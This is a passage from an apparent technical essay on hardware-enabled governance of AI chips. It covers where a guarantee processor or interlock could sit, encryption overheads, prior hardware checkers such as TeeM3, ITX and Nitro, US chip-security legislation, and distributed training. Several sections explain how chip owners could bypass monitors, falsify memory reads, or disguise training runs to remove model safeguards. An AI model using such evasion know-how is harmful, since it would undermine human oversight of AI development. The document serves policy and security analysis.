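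Some keys control the chip as a whole. In *flexHEG*, a talk about his original concept, Davidad described fuses buried among physical structures whose irregularities generate the keys to the accelerator's memory. Tampering would destroy the keys and leave the chip useless. Petrie and Aarne mention a simpler version, in which firmware stops the accelerator unless it regularly receives a fresh licence. Both versions control whether the chip runs but not what it computes or where it sends the results, so the paths still need a monitor.

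### Positions inside the package

Every path that carries data or instructions into the accelerator ends on its main die, so a guarantee processor there could in principle cover them all, including HBM and NVLink. But a control core on the die can read memory without being able to block ordinary transfers that bypass it. The maker would have to route the links through the guarantee processor or give it the power to halt them.

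Davidad expects the guarantee processor to end up on the die. He said the original design had a separate coprocessor because the plan was to demonstrate the idea with an existing Nvidia chip. A future chip could include the coprocessor on the same piece of silicon, as many Intel CPUs do with the Management Engine, a small isolated processor with its own firmware. The coprocessor would block any code not approved under the compliance rules. This would give it in-line control over instructions, which most of the outer positions lack. It would still rely on the accelerator to run only the approved code.

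Putting the guarantee processor on the same die as the accelerator also means that nobody can divert a batch of accelerators before the guarantee processors are added, because the factory prints both circuits from the same mask. To change the signals between the two circuits, an attacker would probably need something like a focused ion beam machine, which cuts and deposits material at microscopic scale.

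Petrie and Aarne warn that guarantee logic spread throughout the accelerator would be hard for outsiders to audit and hard to move to other chips. They suggest confining it to a dedicated block with a published design. An auditor could then check the block, but would also need to examine the rest of the die, which the maker keeps confidential, to confirm that every link runs through the block.

The fastest way to deploy a guarantee processor would be as new firmware on the control cores already on the die. This needs no new hardware, but the chipmaker would have to sign the firmware, and auditors would have to gain confidence in code running on a proprietary chip.

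A chiplet, a separate die inside the same package, is easier to audit because a different company could design and make it, and inspectors could scan samples without learning the accelerator's secrets. It mediates whichever links the designers route through it. Routing NVLink and the host link through it would leave HBM as the main unmediated data path. Routing HBM through it as well is much harder, because space beside the memory is tight and the layout affects memory latency. A chiplet loses some supply-chain protection, since whoever assembles the package could leave it out or wire around it.

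The guarantee processor could also sit in or near the high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In April 2025, HBM had little or no programmable logic, but Samsung and SK Hynix, two of the main manufacturers, were trying to add processors in or near the memory so that some calculations could be done there. A guarantee processor there would have direct access to weights and intermediate results. HBM is hard to manufacture and every leading accelerator uses it, so one design might work for many kinds of chip.

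A guarantee processor in the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) could refuse to return data or keep it encrypted. The accelerator would have trouble deceiving the processor about what the memory holds, since a large model fits nowhere else in the package. But each HBM stack holds only part of the data, so the processors in several stacks would have to combine their records. They would miss anything that arrives and leaves over NVLink without being stored in HBM. They would also have no direct record of what the arithmetic units do between memory reads and writes.

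### Positions on the board and in the host

The NIC sits in the path of scale-out network traffic, and an operator can replace it with another manufacturer's, as Amazon does in its own NVL72 systems. Petrie and Aarne base their retrofittable interlock on the NIC for these two reasons.

A card in a spare PCIe slot would be less disruptive. An NVL72 compute tray has eight slots for drives, and some may be empty. Nvidia lets third-party devices read HBM by DMA, so such a card could sample the accelerator's memory, but it could only read. Petrie and Aarne point out that the reads pass through several components on the way, where a sophisticated owner could falsify them. Nvidia would also have to change its confidential computing mode, which blocked this kind of access in 2025.

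Newer servers put the BMC on a replaceable board called a Datacenter Secure Control Module (DC-SCM). The NVL72's version is 10 per cent smaller than the standard but uses the same electrical connections. An operator can replace it without changing the motherboard, and training speed depends on it less than on the NIC. It already measures power and might be able to read HBM. Petrie and Aarne object that it sits off the main data path, so an attacker could more easily falsify what it reads.

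However, the control module does sit in line on the management path, which carries most of the rack's incoming firmware. A guarantee processor there could reject a firmware package, which a back-end NIC never handles, and could switch the tray off. It would work better alongside a NIC interlock than as a replacement for one.

Running the guarantee processor as software on the host is the quickest option. It would run in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the CPU that produces signed evidence of the software it has loaded. Petrie and Aarne describe work by the companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab on records of how a developer trained a model. In EQTY's approach, keys inside the CPU and GPU sign a session key along with a record of the initial software. The session key then signs any data or code loaded later. An auditor who receives the full logs can check them against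 the signatures.

This makes records hard to forge, but it does not stop the owner from starting the machine with other software. The host also does not handle the data that GPUs exchange over NVLink or that a NIC writes directly into a GPU's memory. The signatures depend on hardware keys in both chips, and Nvidia did not claim that its version could withstand sophisticated physical tampering. Petrie and Aarne think this approach might be enough for domestic regulation, where a large effort to break the mechanism would be hard to hide, but probably not against a state with unrestricted access to the machines.

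| Position | Paths it can cover | Paths it misses | Can it block? | What it takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator die | Potentially all, including instructions | Any the maker does not route through it | Yes, if the maker puts it in line | The wiring of the rest of the die |
| Chiplet | External links; HBM with difficulty | Transfers within the main die | Yes, on the links routed through it | That no link goes around it |
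| HBM | Whatever its stack stores | Data that never reach HBM | Yes, by refusing reads or withholding a key | What the chip does between reads and writes |
| NIC | One port on the scale-out network | NVLink, host link, HBM, management | Yes, on its own port | All work that stays off that network |
| PCIe slot | Samples of HBM | Everything else | No | Truthful answers to its reads |
| Server control module | Firmware, power, sensor readings | Nearly all workload traffic | Firmware and power only | Truthful answers to memory reads |
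| Host software | Commands and data sent by the host | NVLink, and DMA by other devices | No, since the owner can run other software | The CPU's and GPU's keys, and faithful execution |

### How an interlock handles data

An interlock sits in the data path and could be a block on the die, a chiplet, part of the HBM, or a separate device that works as a network relay or switch.

The full design places the guarantee processor in the path of messages between accelerators and also gives it control of the encryption keys. An outgoing message first enters a buffer, a small holding memory in the sender's interlock. The guarantee processor can read the buffer, update its records and apply the rules. If the rules allow the transfer, an encryption engine encrypts the message with a key that the guarantee processor has given only to approved recipients. A second interlock at the receiving end decrypts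 the message, checks that nobody has altered it, and holds it in its own buffer before passing it to the accelerator. Because the guarantee processors hand out the keys, they can identify which chips belong to the cluster.

Moving data at these speeds takes large, specialised circuits, which would make the third 1972 requirement harder to meet if the guarantee processor had to contain them. Petrie and Aarne would prefer to give the guarantee processor direct access to a simple part of the path, such as the buffer, and direct control over the encryption hardware, while other circuits handle the high-speed data. In their specification for a NIC, the encryption engine ideally runs at 800 or 1,600 gigabits a second, but the guarantee processor only needs to be able to read a small fraction of the data passing through the buffer. All traffic would therefore need the guarantee processor's permission,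 but it would inspect only a sample of the contents.

The fast circuits still belong to the trusted computing base. If a NIC has any route from its network port to the accelerator that avoids the buffer, all traffic could bypass the guarantee processor even when the processor works perfectly. Confirming that a commercial NIC has no such route requires the manufacturer's design files, or at least its help.

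An easier version would leave out the encryption and only read the buffer. Unless it can also hold the buffer back, this version can only observe, despite sitting where an interlock would. Even the full version has a disadvantage compared with a sensor off to the side, because it has to keep up with the link and designers may have to upgrade it whenever the link gets faster.

### Whether the interlock is the only way in

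Petrie and Aarne describe the interlock as the only path by which data and instructions enter the accelerator. Similarly, an essay from IFP, a Washington think tank, by a co-author of the flexHEG report says that an interlock permits robust verification "without needing to trust the rest of the hardware stack". Both statements could be true of an interlock that covers every link at the edge of the package, but they are not true of one in the back-end NIC of an NVL72.

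Most of the data travel over NVLink without passing through a NIC. The instructions also bypass the back-end NIC. They come from the host CPU, which loads its own software from the front-end network or a local drive. Older servers have the same gap, because the NIC is a separate device on the PCIe bus.

In the earlier example, an owner retrains a 70-billion-parameter model to remove its safeguards. The owner loads the model and the training data from a drive, launches the job from the host CPUs, lets the GPUs exchange updates over NVLink, and saves the result to another drive. None of this traffic passes through the 72 back-end NICs, so their guarantee processors would correctly record no activity.

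Petrie and Aarne recommend the NIC because it carries traffic between accelerators in different nodes. Their appendix describes the NVLink switches separately.

One remedy is to move the boundary outwards so that the secure enclosure holds the whole rack. Nearly all the workload's traffic then enters the enclosure through the NICs, so the claim becomes roughly true of the rack, though not of the accelerator. This would require interlocks on the 36 front-end cards as well as the 72 back-end ones, and something else to control the management ports and drives. Work that a rack can do by itself would still be unmediated.

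Moving the interlock inwards, to the NVLink ports or switches, would keep the claim closer to its original meaning. Putting it at the ports would require changing the accelerator package, and putting it in the switches would require changing equipment that Nvidia designs.

A NIC interlock could also try to monitor work inside the racks by reading HBM through DMA. It would sit in line with network traffic but would only read memory. Petrie and Aarne leave open how hard it would be to falsify the overall record if an attacker could fake the memory reads but not the network traffic. Until someone answers that question, the NIC version mediates communication between racks and only gathers evidence about work inside them.

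### What encrypting each path would cost

If the NIC is the wrong place to cover NVLink, the obvious worry about the right place is speed. Petrie and Aarne made a rough estimate for an H100, using AES-GCM, a standard method that hides data and also detects changes to them. With a 256-bit key, AES takes 14 rounds of about four operations each, which they round to 50 operations per byte. Authentication adds about half as much again, for a total of 75. The H100 can perform 1.98×10^15 eight-bit operations a second. The share of that capacity needed for each path is its bandwidth times 75, divided by the total:

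- NVLink: 900×10^9 × 75 ÷ (1.98×10^15) = about 3%
- HBM: 3,000×10^9 × 75 ÷ (1.98×10^15) = about 11%
- PCIe: 128×10^9 × 75 ÷ (1.98×10^15) = about 0.5%

The PCIe calculation in the published report mistakenly repeats the HBM bandwidth of 3,000×10^9, which would give 11 per cent again. The printed answer of 0.5 per cent is right and follows from the 128 gigabytes a second that Petrie and Aarne give elsewhere.

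The percentages are an order-of-magnitude guide to the power and board space that encryption hardware would need, though a dedicated engine might need less. Nobody proposes to run the encryption on the GPU's matrix units, which are built for other work. The percentages are similar for newer equipment, because both the links and the arithmetic have become much faster. With the NVL72's bandwidths and about 5×10^15 eight-bit operations a second per GPU, NVLink comes to 2.7 per cent and HBM to 12 per cent.

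Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that owners might accept cost increases of 1 to 2 per cent in typical circumstances, 5 per cent if regulations require it, and 20 per cent with high-level political support. If these percentages are roughly comparable to the overheads of encryption, owners would accept encrypting PCIe in typical circumstances, NVLink if the law required it, and HBM only with something like a treaty.

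Delay could matter as much as capacity, because accelerators wait for one another's results. AES-GCM suits this need because it generates a stream of masking bits from the key and a counter, not the data, so the hardware can prepare the stream in advance and combine it with each message in one quick step. The authentication code can follow separately. Using the same starting value twice with one key is dangerous, because it can allow an attacker to work out secret key material. Real implementations can also be slower than the theory, as with Nvidia's encryption of PCIe traffic on the H100, which adds noticeable latency.

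Petrie and Aarne propose a less demanding scheme for an interlock that cannot keep up. The sender attaches genuine authentication codes to a secret, random selection of data blocks and dummy codes to the rest, and the receiver checks a smaller random selection. Authenticating one block in ten would take about a tenth of the work. But the data travel unencrypted, so the guarantee processor can no longer control who can read them, and an attacker who changes a single block has a good chance of going undetected.

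On these figures, encryption for an NVLink interlock would use about 3 per cent of an accelerator's capacity. That is noticeable, but it is a smaller obstacle than getting access to the package or the switches.

### The 1972 warning about retrofits

The Air Force panel thought there was little chance of making a finished system secure, and most of the positions outside the package are attempts to do that. Anderson, explaining the panel's reasoning, called security a matter of "completeness rather than degree". The controls must govern both what users do and what the many parts of the operating system do on their behalf, so an add-on that covers only some of those actions leaves the others open.

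After a successful attack on one large commercial system, the user and the manufacturer spent 10 to 15 person-years over six months making and testing more than 250 changes to the operating system. The panel estimated that finding and exploiting another flaw in a system repaired this way would cost about $8,000, compared with less than $3,000 for an unrepaired one.

Defenders of an interlock can reply that the panel objected to patches inside software that had too many privileges and too many flaws to find. An interlock leaves the accelerator's flaws in place and puts a new device, designed for security from the beginning, on the paths in and out. If nothing can get in or out except through that device, a flaw inside the accelerator does not open a way around the device.

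Anderson's own report partly supports this reply. The panel distinguished patching a system from rebuilding selected parts of it, and wanted a study of whether added hardware, which it called "appliques", could reduce the cost of rebuilding. It budgeted $3.5 million for one such repair and would have stopped if an early analysis showed it was infeasible. It also recommended looking at designs that divide the operating system's functions among physically separate machines.

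The panel's proposal for a secure query system on an existing Honeywell computer is an even closer parallel. Users could look things up in a database, and a new mechanism would check every reference to it. The panel thought this could work on top of an operating system it considered hopeless for general use.

The panel recommended the query system only under two conditions, and an accelerator meets neither. First, users had to be unable to write their own programs, but accelerator users routinely write kernels. Petrie and Aarne consider giving developers access only through a framework with a limited set of operations, which would be the modern equivalent of the query language. A NIC could not enforce this restriction because it does not control what the host launches. Second, the operator had to accept no further updates to the manufacturer's software, since an update could introduce a trap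 door. Accelerators receive firmware updates throughout their working lives, and if the monitor did not check them, security would depend on every update being free of trap doors.

The reply therefore works for an interlock that covers every path, provided its rule can be checked from the traffic on those paths. It is weaker for a NIC in an NVL72, because NVLink and the host link bypass the NIC. It doesn't help new firmware on the GPU's control cores or software on the host, because both put the checks inside the unverified system. A card in a PCIe slot avoids the objection only because it doesn't mediate.

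### Deployment times and the law in late 2026

Petrie and Aarne estimate that hardware built into the accelerator would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace unmodified chips from leading AI development, counting from when a manufacturer begins serious work. Manufacturers might need one to four years to add the changes to all the leading designs. After a new generation goes on sale, the previous one takes another 2.7 to 3.9 years to lose its usefulness for frontier work, according to an analysis by the research institute Epoch AI. If serious work began in December 2026, displacement would be complete between the second half of 2030 and late 2034. It would take longer if the stock of computing power grew more slowly, because old chips would remain useful for longer.

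A retrofit, or a firmware update with the manufacturers' help, could be ready in two to four years if integration is straightforward. Petrie and Aarne treat the difficulty of integration as the main uncertainty. Operators of very large data centres have their own network hardware and ways of setting up clusters, which would be expensive to replace. If integration proved difficult, deployment would have to wait for accelerator designers to build the feature in.

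The lower end of that range looks optimistic compared with the three-year, $30 million (approximately) research programme that the IFP essay proposes. The programme would aim to demonstrate a mature prototype in a realistic setting, and industry would then develop the design to full maturity. A programme that started today would miss the original target of large-scale deployment by 2027, which would have put flexHEG into the data centres now under construction.

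Legislation could shorten these times by requiring manufacturers to take part, but the American bills closest to passing have a different purpose. The proposed Chip Security Act is meant to detect the illegal diversion of chips. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), by a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, quotes the text of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March. Within a year of enactment, exported chips would need a "chip security mechanism" for verifying whether anyone has illegally diverted them. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or something physical, and periodic audits at the customer's site would count.

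In an interview with Tavenner, Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said that he and his colleagues assessed five kinds of location check and that only two, physical inspections and ping-based verification, met their standards. In the ping-based method, trusted servers exchange signals with the chip and time the exchange to estimate how far away it is. This gives evidence of the chip's location but no information about its workload, and the check is not in line with any of the paths that the workload uses.

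According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026), the Semiconductor Industry Association called even these requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", while Nvidia's representatives privately told Representative Bill Foster that the company could meet them. Foster intends to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced GPUs. Depending on how it worked, a licence could control whether the whole chip runs. That would be closer to mediation than a location check is, but it still would not control individual transfers.

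Lawmakers want to attach the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, a move Chow (2026) reported in July in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. On 3 December, Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relayed a Politico report that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee had signalled his support for the first time. A day later, Faisal (2026) wrote in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that the chair's approval was the last one needed and that the text of the defence package could appear within days.

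The committee's version leaves room for stronger mechanisms later. The Commerce Department would have two years to assess "enhanced" mechanisms and could then take up to two more to require them. If the act became law in December 2026, the requirement could come as late as the end of 2030, soon after the earliest date by which integrated guarantee processors could have displaced older chips. But the committee weakened this clause from "shall" to "may", and the provisions Rehman quotes do not require putting anything on the accelerator's data path.

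## What existing hardware checkers beside accelerators achieve

Engineers have built small units that check an accelerator's memory accesses or messages. Most of them protect one program's data from other software on the same machine, which is a different job from a guarantee processor's. These units are still the best evidence of how much overhead mediation adds when chip designers plan for it from the start.

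### The IOMMU

The simplest of these checkers is the input-output memory management unit (IOMMU), a standard part of server processors. It limits which parts of main memory a device can reach by DMA. The operating system divides the memory into pages, usually of 4,096 bytes, and writes a table for each device listing the pages it may use. When a device requests a read or write, the IOMMU looks up the address in that device's table. If the table allows the access, the IOMMU translates the address into a physical location and passes the request on. Otherwise it blocks the request. Together, these tables implement the access matrix of 1972, with devices as subjects and pages as objects.

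The table is too big to fit in the IOMMU, which stores only recently used entries and has to fetch any others from main memory while the device waits. Neural networks read so much data that the entries keep displacing one another. In *sNPU* (2024), Feng, Feng and colleagues measured the effect on a small AI accelerator. It lost almost 10 per cent of its speed with 32 stored entries and up to nearly 20 per cent with four.

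The IOMMU also can't protect anything smaller than a page. *Adaptive CHERI Compartmentalization for Heterogeneous Accelerators* (Cheng, Markettos and colleagues, 2025) points out that a device with access to one buffer can also read any other buffer on the same page. Software can give every buffer its own pages, but then large buffers need many entries. A 40-megabyte matrix, an ordinary size for a language model, fills nearly 10,000 standard pages, though larger pages reduce the number.

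Two other limitations matter more for a guarantee processor. The operating system writes the IOMMU's tables, so it is part of the trusted computing base, but the accelerator's owner controls it. The IOMMU also guards only the host's memory, so a GPU can read and write its own HBM without going through the IOMMU.

### Faster and finer memory checks

Feng's team designed sNPU for neural processing units (NPUs), the small AI accelerators inside phone chips. A phone's NPU may run a confidential model alongside one from an unknown developer, and the NPU can often access memory that holds sensitive data such as the owner's facial features.

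The first part of sNPU, the Guarder, replaces the IOMMU. An NPU needs only a few blocks of data for each calculation (inputs, weights and outputs), and each block is contiguous in memory. The Guarder therefore needs no page table, only a few registers that hold address ranges and permissions. It checks each transfer once, before the DMA hardware splits it into packets (of 64 bytes, for example), whereas an IOMMU checks every packet. This cut the number of lookups to about 5 per cent of the IOMMU's and removed the slowdown.

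The second part, the Isolator, covers memory and connections inside the NPU, which an IOMMU can't reach. Every line of on-chip memory gets an extra bit that marks it as secure or normal. In a core's private memory, the core can't read a line whose mark differs from its own. It can overwrite the line, which changes the mark, so it can reuse the space without seeing the old data. The LeftoverLocals attack, which affected Apple, AMD and Qualcomm chips, had recovered another user's conversation with a language model from data left in this kind of memory. Messages between cores also carry a secure or normal mark, and a core rejects any message with the wrong one.

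The third part, the Monitor, is trusted software on the CPU. It sets the registers and marks, and checks that a secure task's code is what the user expects. It has 12,854 lines of code, mostly cryptography, while the driver for one open NPU design has 631,063. The driver, compiler and machine-learning framework can stay untrusted. The designers trust the added circuits, the secure part of the CPU and the software that runs there.

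Feng and colleagues tested the design on field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips that engineers can rewire to imitate a new design. They ran six neural networks and found no loss of speed. The design added about 1 per cent more on-chip memory and hardly any more logic. By comparison, saving and clearing the on-chip memory at the shortest intervals slowed the work by about 25 per cent. But the simulated chip's main memory delivered only 16 gigabytes a second, a five-hundredth of the HBM rate of one GPU in the NVL72.

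A year later, Cheng and colleagues put a checker between the accelerator and memory without changing the accelerator at all. They started from CHERI, an extension to ordinary processors that replaces pointers (the numbers that tell a program where its data are) with *capabilities*. A capability also carries the limits of the memory region and the operations allowed there. Programs can narrow a capability but never widen it, and a hidden tag bit marks the valid ones. Existing accelerators can't handle capabilities, so a unit called the CapChecker holds them instead:

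1. Before a task starts, a trusted driver on the CPU sets aside each buffer the task needs. It sends the buffer's capability to the CapChecker over a connection that the accelerator cannot use.
2. The CapChecker stores the capability in a table under the numbers of the task and buffer.
3. When the accelerator makes a memory request, the CapChecker finds the matching capability and compares the address and operation with it.
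4. It forwards a legal request. An illegal one raises an alarm and leaves a record of which buffer's capability the request violated.
5. It clears the tag on anything the accelerator writes, so the accelerator cannot forge a capability in memory.

The third step depends on how the accelerator is wired. If each buffer has its own port, the port identifies the buffer. If all requests share one port, the driver puts the buffer's number in the top eight bits of the address, and a program that can compute arbitrary addresses may change those bits. In that case, the CapChecker can still separate tasks from each other, but not the buffers within a task. A guarantee processor that treats the accelerator as a black box would have the same problem with any label the accelerator supplies.

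In tests on 19 small programs, each with its own accelerator design, the CapChecker slowed the system by 1.4 per cent on average. The worst case was a very short task, which went from 3,863 to 5,020 clock cycles. The circuit added about 15 per cent to the area of a small prototype. Its size depends on the number of buffers it must track, not the size of the accelerator, so it would be a much smaller fraction of a big chip.

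Cheng and colleagues assume that the operating system, driver and hardware are trustworthy. They also exclude GPUs and TPUs, which manage memory in more complicated ways, although they think the approach suits some other AI chips, such as Cerebras's. The 1.4 per cent figure therefore can't be carried over to the accelerators flexHEG mainly concerns.

### M3 and TeeM3

The closest existing design to an interlock comes from the Barkhausen Institut in Dresden. *TeeM3* (Asmussen, Haas and colleagues, 2026) builds on M3, an earlier research platform that combines a chip design with an operating system. An M3 chip consists of tiles, each containing a processor core, an accelerator or a block of memory. A tile connects to the rest of the chip only through its trusted communication unit (TCU).

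By default, a TCU lets nothing through. The M3 kernel runs on its own tile and connects two tiles by setting up *endpoints* in their TCUs. A send endpoint on one tile and a receive endpoint on another form a message channel. A memory endpoint lets a tile use DMA to reach a particular region of memory elsewhere. Only the kernel can create these channels, and the TCU doesn't depend on any software inside the tile. The contents of a tile can therefore be a black box, as Petrie and Aarne want for the accelerator.

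M3's weakness is that its kernel can change any connection between components. TeeM3 adds two mechanisms to each TCU to protect a user's program even if the kernel is malicious.

The first, *exclusive memory regions*, checks requests at the receiving end. The TCU of a memory tile has 16 registers, each holding an address range and the number of the tile that owns it. If a request touches one of these ranges, the TCU refuses it unless the sender's tile number matches an owner's. For reads, the TCU fetches the data while it checks and discards the data if the check fails.

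The second mechanism is *locking*. Once a program locks its tile, the kernel can only propose changes to the tile's channels. The TCU freezes the affected endpoint until the program inspects and accepts the new setting. The kernel can still reset the tile, so a faulty program can't occupy it forever. Each reset increases a counter in the TCU and invalidates the old channels, which stops the kernel from killing a program and connecting an impostor in its place.

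A separate tile, the root of trust, starts first. It records a digital fingerprint of the software it loads, manages the exclusive regions, and signs a report of the fingerprints and TCU settings so that others can check them remotely. Users must trust this tile, the TCUs, the on-chip network and whichever core or accelerator runs their program. A malicious kernel can stop the program but can't read or alter its data.

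Asmussen and colleagues built the system on an FPGA with eight processing tiles and two memory tiles, including accelerators for encryption and hashing. Access to ordinary memory slowed by less than 1.5 per cent, even with all 16 regions in use, because the check runs during the roughly 40 clock cycles the memory takes to respond. Access to another tile's on-chip memory, which responds in a single cycle, slowed by up to 20 per cent. Complete tasks that used the accelerators took less than 5 per cent longer, and most of the added time was setup.

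A TCU with the new protections takes 57 per cent as much logic as a simple processor core and 18 per cent as much as a more powerful one. It would be tiny beside a data-centre GPU, but a version that could carry a GPU's traffic would have to be larger, because buffers for moving data already take up most of the unit.

The trusted software has about 73,000 instructions, down from 248,000 in the original M3. The original was about the size of GCOS III, which the 1972 panel judged too big to verify, although instruction counts from such different machines are only roughly comparable.

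In TeeM3, an accelerator can use memory inside its own tile without going through the TCU. If a designer treated a GPU and its HBM as one tile, the largest data path would again be unmediated. The tiles also share the network and main memory, so timing channels like Lampson's remain possible. The design protects main memory from physical attacks only with added encryption.

### Encryption at the edge of Graphcore's chip

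An earlier project, ITX, offered more protection against physical attackers. *Confidential Computing within an AI Accelerator* (Vaswani, Volos and colleagues, 2023) describes ITX as a set of extensions to Graphcore's AI accelerator, the Intelligence Processing Unit (IPU). It was meant to let several organisations train a model on confidential data in a cloud that none of them trusts. In its threat model, the attacker may control all the software on the host and have physical access to it, but cannot open or corrupt the chip packages.

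ITX has a security chip on the circuit board and four encryption engines on the IPU itself, between the PCIe connection and the computing cores. A job runs as follows:

1. The security chip switches the IPU into a trusted mode, in which the host can no longer reach its memory or settings. It then wipes the memory.
2. It signs a report that identifies the chip, its settings and the job. The model's developer and the owners of the data check the report and send their keys to the security chip in encrypted form.
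3. The security chip loads the keys into the encryption engines. As the cores fetch the program and data from the host, in blocks of up to a kilobyte, the engines decrypt each block and check that nobody has altered it.
4. The cores check the blocks' serial numbers, so the host can't repeat or reorder them. The engines encrypt all results on the way out.
5. Only a reset ends the trusted mode, and the reset wipes the keys and memory.

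The engines are in line and also hold the keys, so this is a small working version of what Petrie and Aarne want from an interlock. Graphcore put it into a real chip, where it took up less than 1 per cent of the area. The largest model in the tests took 1,123 seconds to train instead of 1,089, or 3 per cent longer. The smallest took 58 per cent longer. Nearly all the extra time went on starting and ending the job, and only 4 per cent of it on encryption during the run, so a training run that lasted weeks would hardly be slowed.

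However, the engines handle 32 gigabytes a second, and the link between a GPU and its host CPU in the NVL72 is 28 times faster. The tests used a single IPU, and the prototype did not encrypt the links between IPUs. Vaswani and colleagues also had to trust the wiring between the security chip and the IPU. They expected later versions to remove this weakness by putting both on one die.

ITX was experimental, but its main ideas also appeared in commercial products. Nvidia's H100 has its own root of trust and encrypts its PCIe traffic, but unlike ITX, it needs a protected virtual machine on the host CPU. Chip companies developed a standard, TDISP, for connecting accelerators and other devices to such virtual machines. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) contrasts built-in protection like the H100's with attaching an ordinary accelerator to a protected CPU. It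 calls the second approach "not airtight" because the data travel to the accelerator unencrypted. Links between accelerators are outside its scope.

### Amazon's Nitro cards

Amazon Web Services (AWS) introduced its Nitro system in 2017 to protect whole servers. According to AWS's *The components of the Nitro System*, Nitro cards are separate computers that plug into the main board, where customers' software runs. Storage traffic and all access to the outside network go through the cards. They encrypt this traffic with keys that neither the customers' software nor Amazon's staff can read. AWS says the encryption has no practical effect on speed but gives no measurements.

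Nitro also covers some easily forgotten slow paths. A security chip on the main board intercepts writes to the board's firmware and sits between the BMC and the main CPU. It also controls the reset lines, and when the server starts, it holds the CPUs and the BMC in reset until the main Nitro card has checked their firmware. A guarantee processor with the same control over an accelerator would prevent the accelerator from restarting before the guarantee processor and working unmonitored. AWS's *Passive communications design* explains that Nitro components never initiate communication with the outside. They only answer commands, which makes an unexpected outgoing message easy to recognise.

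The cards give GPUs less protection. The Nitro hypervisor, a small program that divides the server into virtual machines, assigns each GPU to a customer. The customer's software then exchanges data with the GPU over what AWS calls a "pass-through connection", without going through a card. Traffic among GPUs also bypasses the cards, including everything sent over NVLink in the NVL72 servers that AWS's *Amazon EC2 P6e UltraServers and P6 instances* describes. Nitro therefore leaves the same gap as an interlock in the NIC.

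In 2024, AWS announced plans to extend Nitro's encryption to Nvidia's GB200 and its own Trainium2 accelerator (AWSInsider, 2024). Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* describes the use of formal verification, or mathematical proof, to check the hypervisor software.

All of this protects customers from one another and from Amazon's own staff. AWS designs the cards, writes their firmware and, according to its *Nitro System security in context*, strictly controls who can enter its data centres. Under an AI treaty, such a company would be one of the parties being inspected.

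### What a guarantee processor could reuse

| System | Accesses it checks | What its designers trust | Cost in speed | Cost in hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOMMU | A device's DMA to host memory | Operating system | Almost 10 to 20% on a small NPU | Already standard in servers |
| sNPU | DMA, on-chip memory, messages between cores | Secure part of the CPU and its software | None measured | About 1% more on-chip memory |
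| CapChecker | An accelerator's DMA | Operating system, driver, all hardware | 1.4% on average | About 15% of a small prototype |
| TeeM3 | Messages and memory requests between tiles | TCUs, on-chip network, root of trust | Under 1.5% for main memory, up to 20% for on-chip memory | One TCU per tile |
| ITX | PCIe traffic | Chip packages, security chip, compiler | 3 to 58%, mostly setup | Under 1% of the chip |
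| Nitro | Network, storage, firmware writes | AWS | No figure | Separate cards and a security chip |

The overheads are low because the checks are simple, mostly comparing an address or a label with a short list. These low overheads suggest that designers could mediate access even to HBM without encrypting it. At 8 terabytes a second, a checker that examined every 64-byte packet would make 125 billion comparisons a second, or more than 60 in each cycle of a 2-gigahertz clock. If it could check whole transfers and needed only 5 per cent as many lookups, as in sNPU, it would make about three per cycle. Nobody in this group has shown that a GPU's less regular memory accesses would allow this.

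In TeeM3, the locked program approves changes to its own channels, which makes sense when the goal is to protect that program. Under an agreement to limit AI development, the program is what needs to be checked, so the guarantee processor would have to approve those changes instead. Part of the mechanism for this already exists, because each TCU has a register that identifies the one tile allowed to manage its exclusive regions, and a designer could put the guarantee processor's number there. The data path could stay much as it is.

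Confidential computing also hides the workload from inspectors as effectively as from thieves. To examine the data in an ITX-style system, a guarantee processor would need access to the keys or a position behind the encryption engines.

Even with full access, checking addresses reveals little about what a computation is for. The owner in the earlier example, who retrains a model to remove its safeguards, uses only his own buffers, so the CapChecker and TeeM3 would correctly allow every access. ITX reveals more, because its report identifies the exact job. The parties can review the source code beforehand, compile it themselves and confirm that the chip is running the same program. But they would have to show one another their training code, which the states in the flexHEG proposal want to avoid.

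The checks with the least overhead also rely on everything being on one chip. A TCU can trust the tile number on a request because the sender's own TCU supplies it and the wires between them are inside the package. Between packages, an owner with physical access could cut into a cable and send requests under another chip's number. The receiving unit would then have to verify cryptographically where each message came from, at NVLink speed.

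## Covering traffic between accelerators in a cluster

Even a perfect monitor on one accelerator can miss a violation, because many rules apply to a whole training run. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) lists two such laws. The EU AI Act requires safety evaluations of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and California's SB 53 imposes transparency and incident-reporting duties above 10^26. One GPU in an NVL72 contributes only about 8×10^21 operations in 90 days, and its work looks the same whether the run is enormous or small.

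According to Petrie and Aarne, a dishonest developer could exploit this in at least two ways. It could claim that 80 per cent of a data centre was serving users and 20 per cent was training, when the whole building was training one model. Or it could present one long run as a series of unrelated shorter ones. Adding up chip hours would not expose either lie, because the false account still explains every hour. The guarantee processors need to track which chips exchanged data and what work the data came from.

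Limiting the bandwidth between groups of chips, the simpler approach discussed for the rack's edge, has become less reliable. Rahman modelled training across many small sites, each with no more computing power than 16 H100s, joined by ordinary internet connections of 100 megabits a second. Each site works alone for a while and then exchanges compressed updates with the others. Based on published results for such methods, Rahman estimates that about $3.8 billion of hardware could exceed 10^26 FLOP this way within two years, although the model would be only as good as one trained in a single cluster with about 2×10^25 FLOP. The connection speed, equal to 12.5 megabytes a second, is only about twice what a rack needs to send users a million words a second. A cap high enough to serve users comfortably could therefore also allow this kind of training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*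 (2026) reaches a similar view of networking restrictions and quotes a warning that their usefulness is "increasingly questionable".

### Turning keys into control of links

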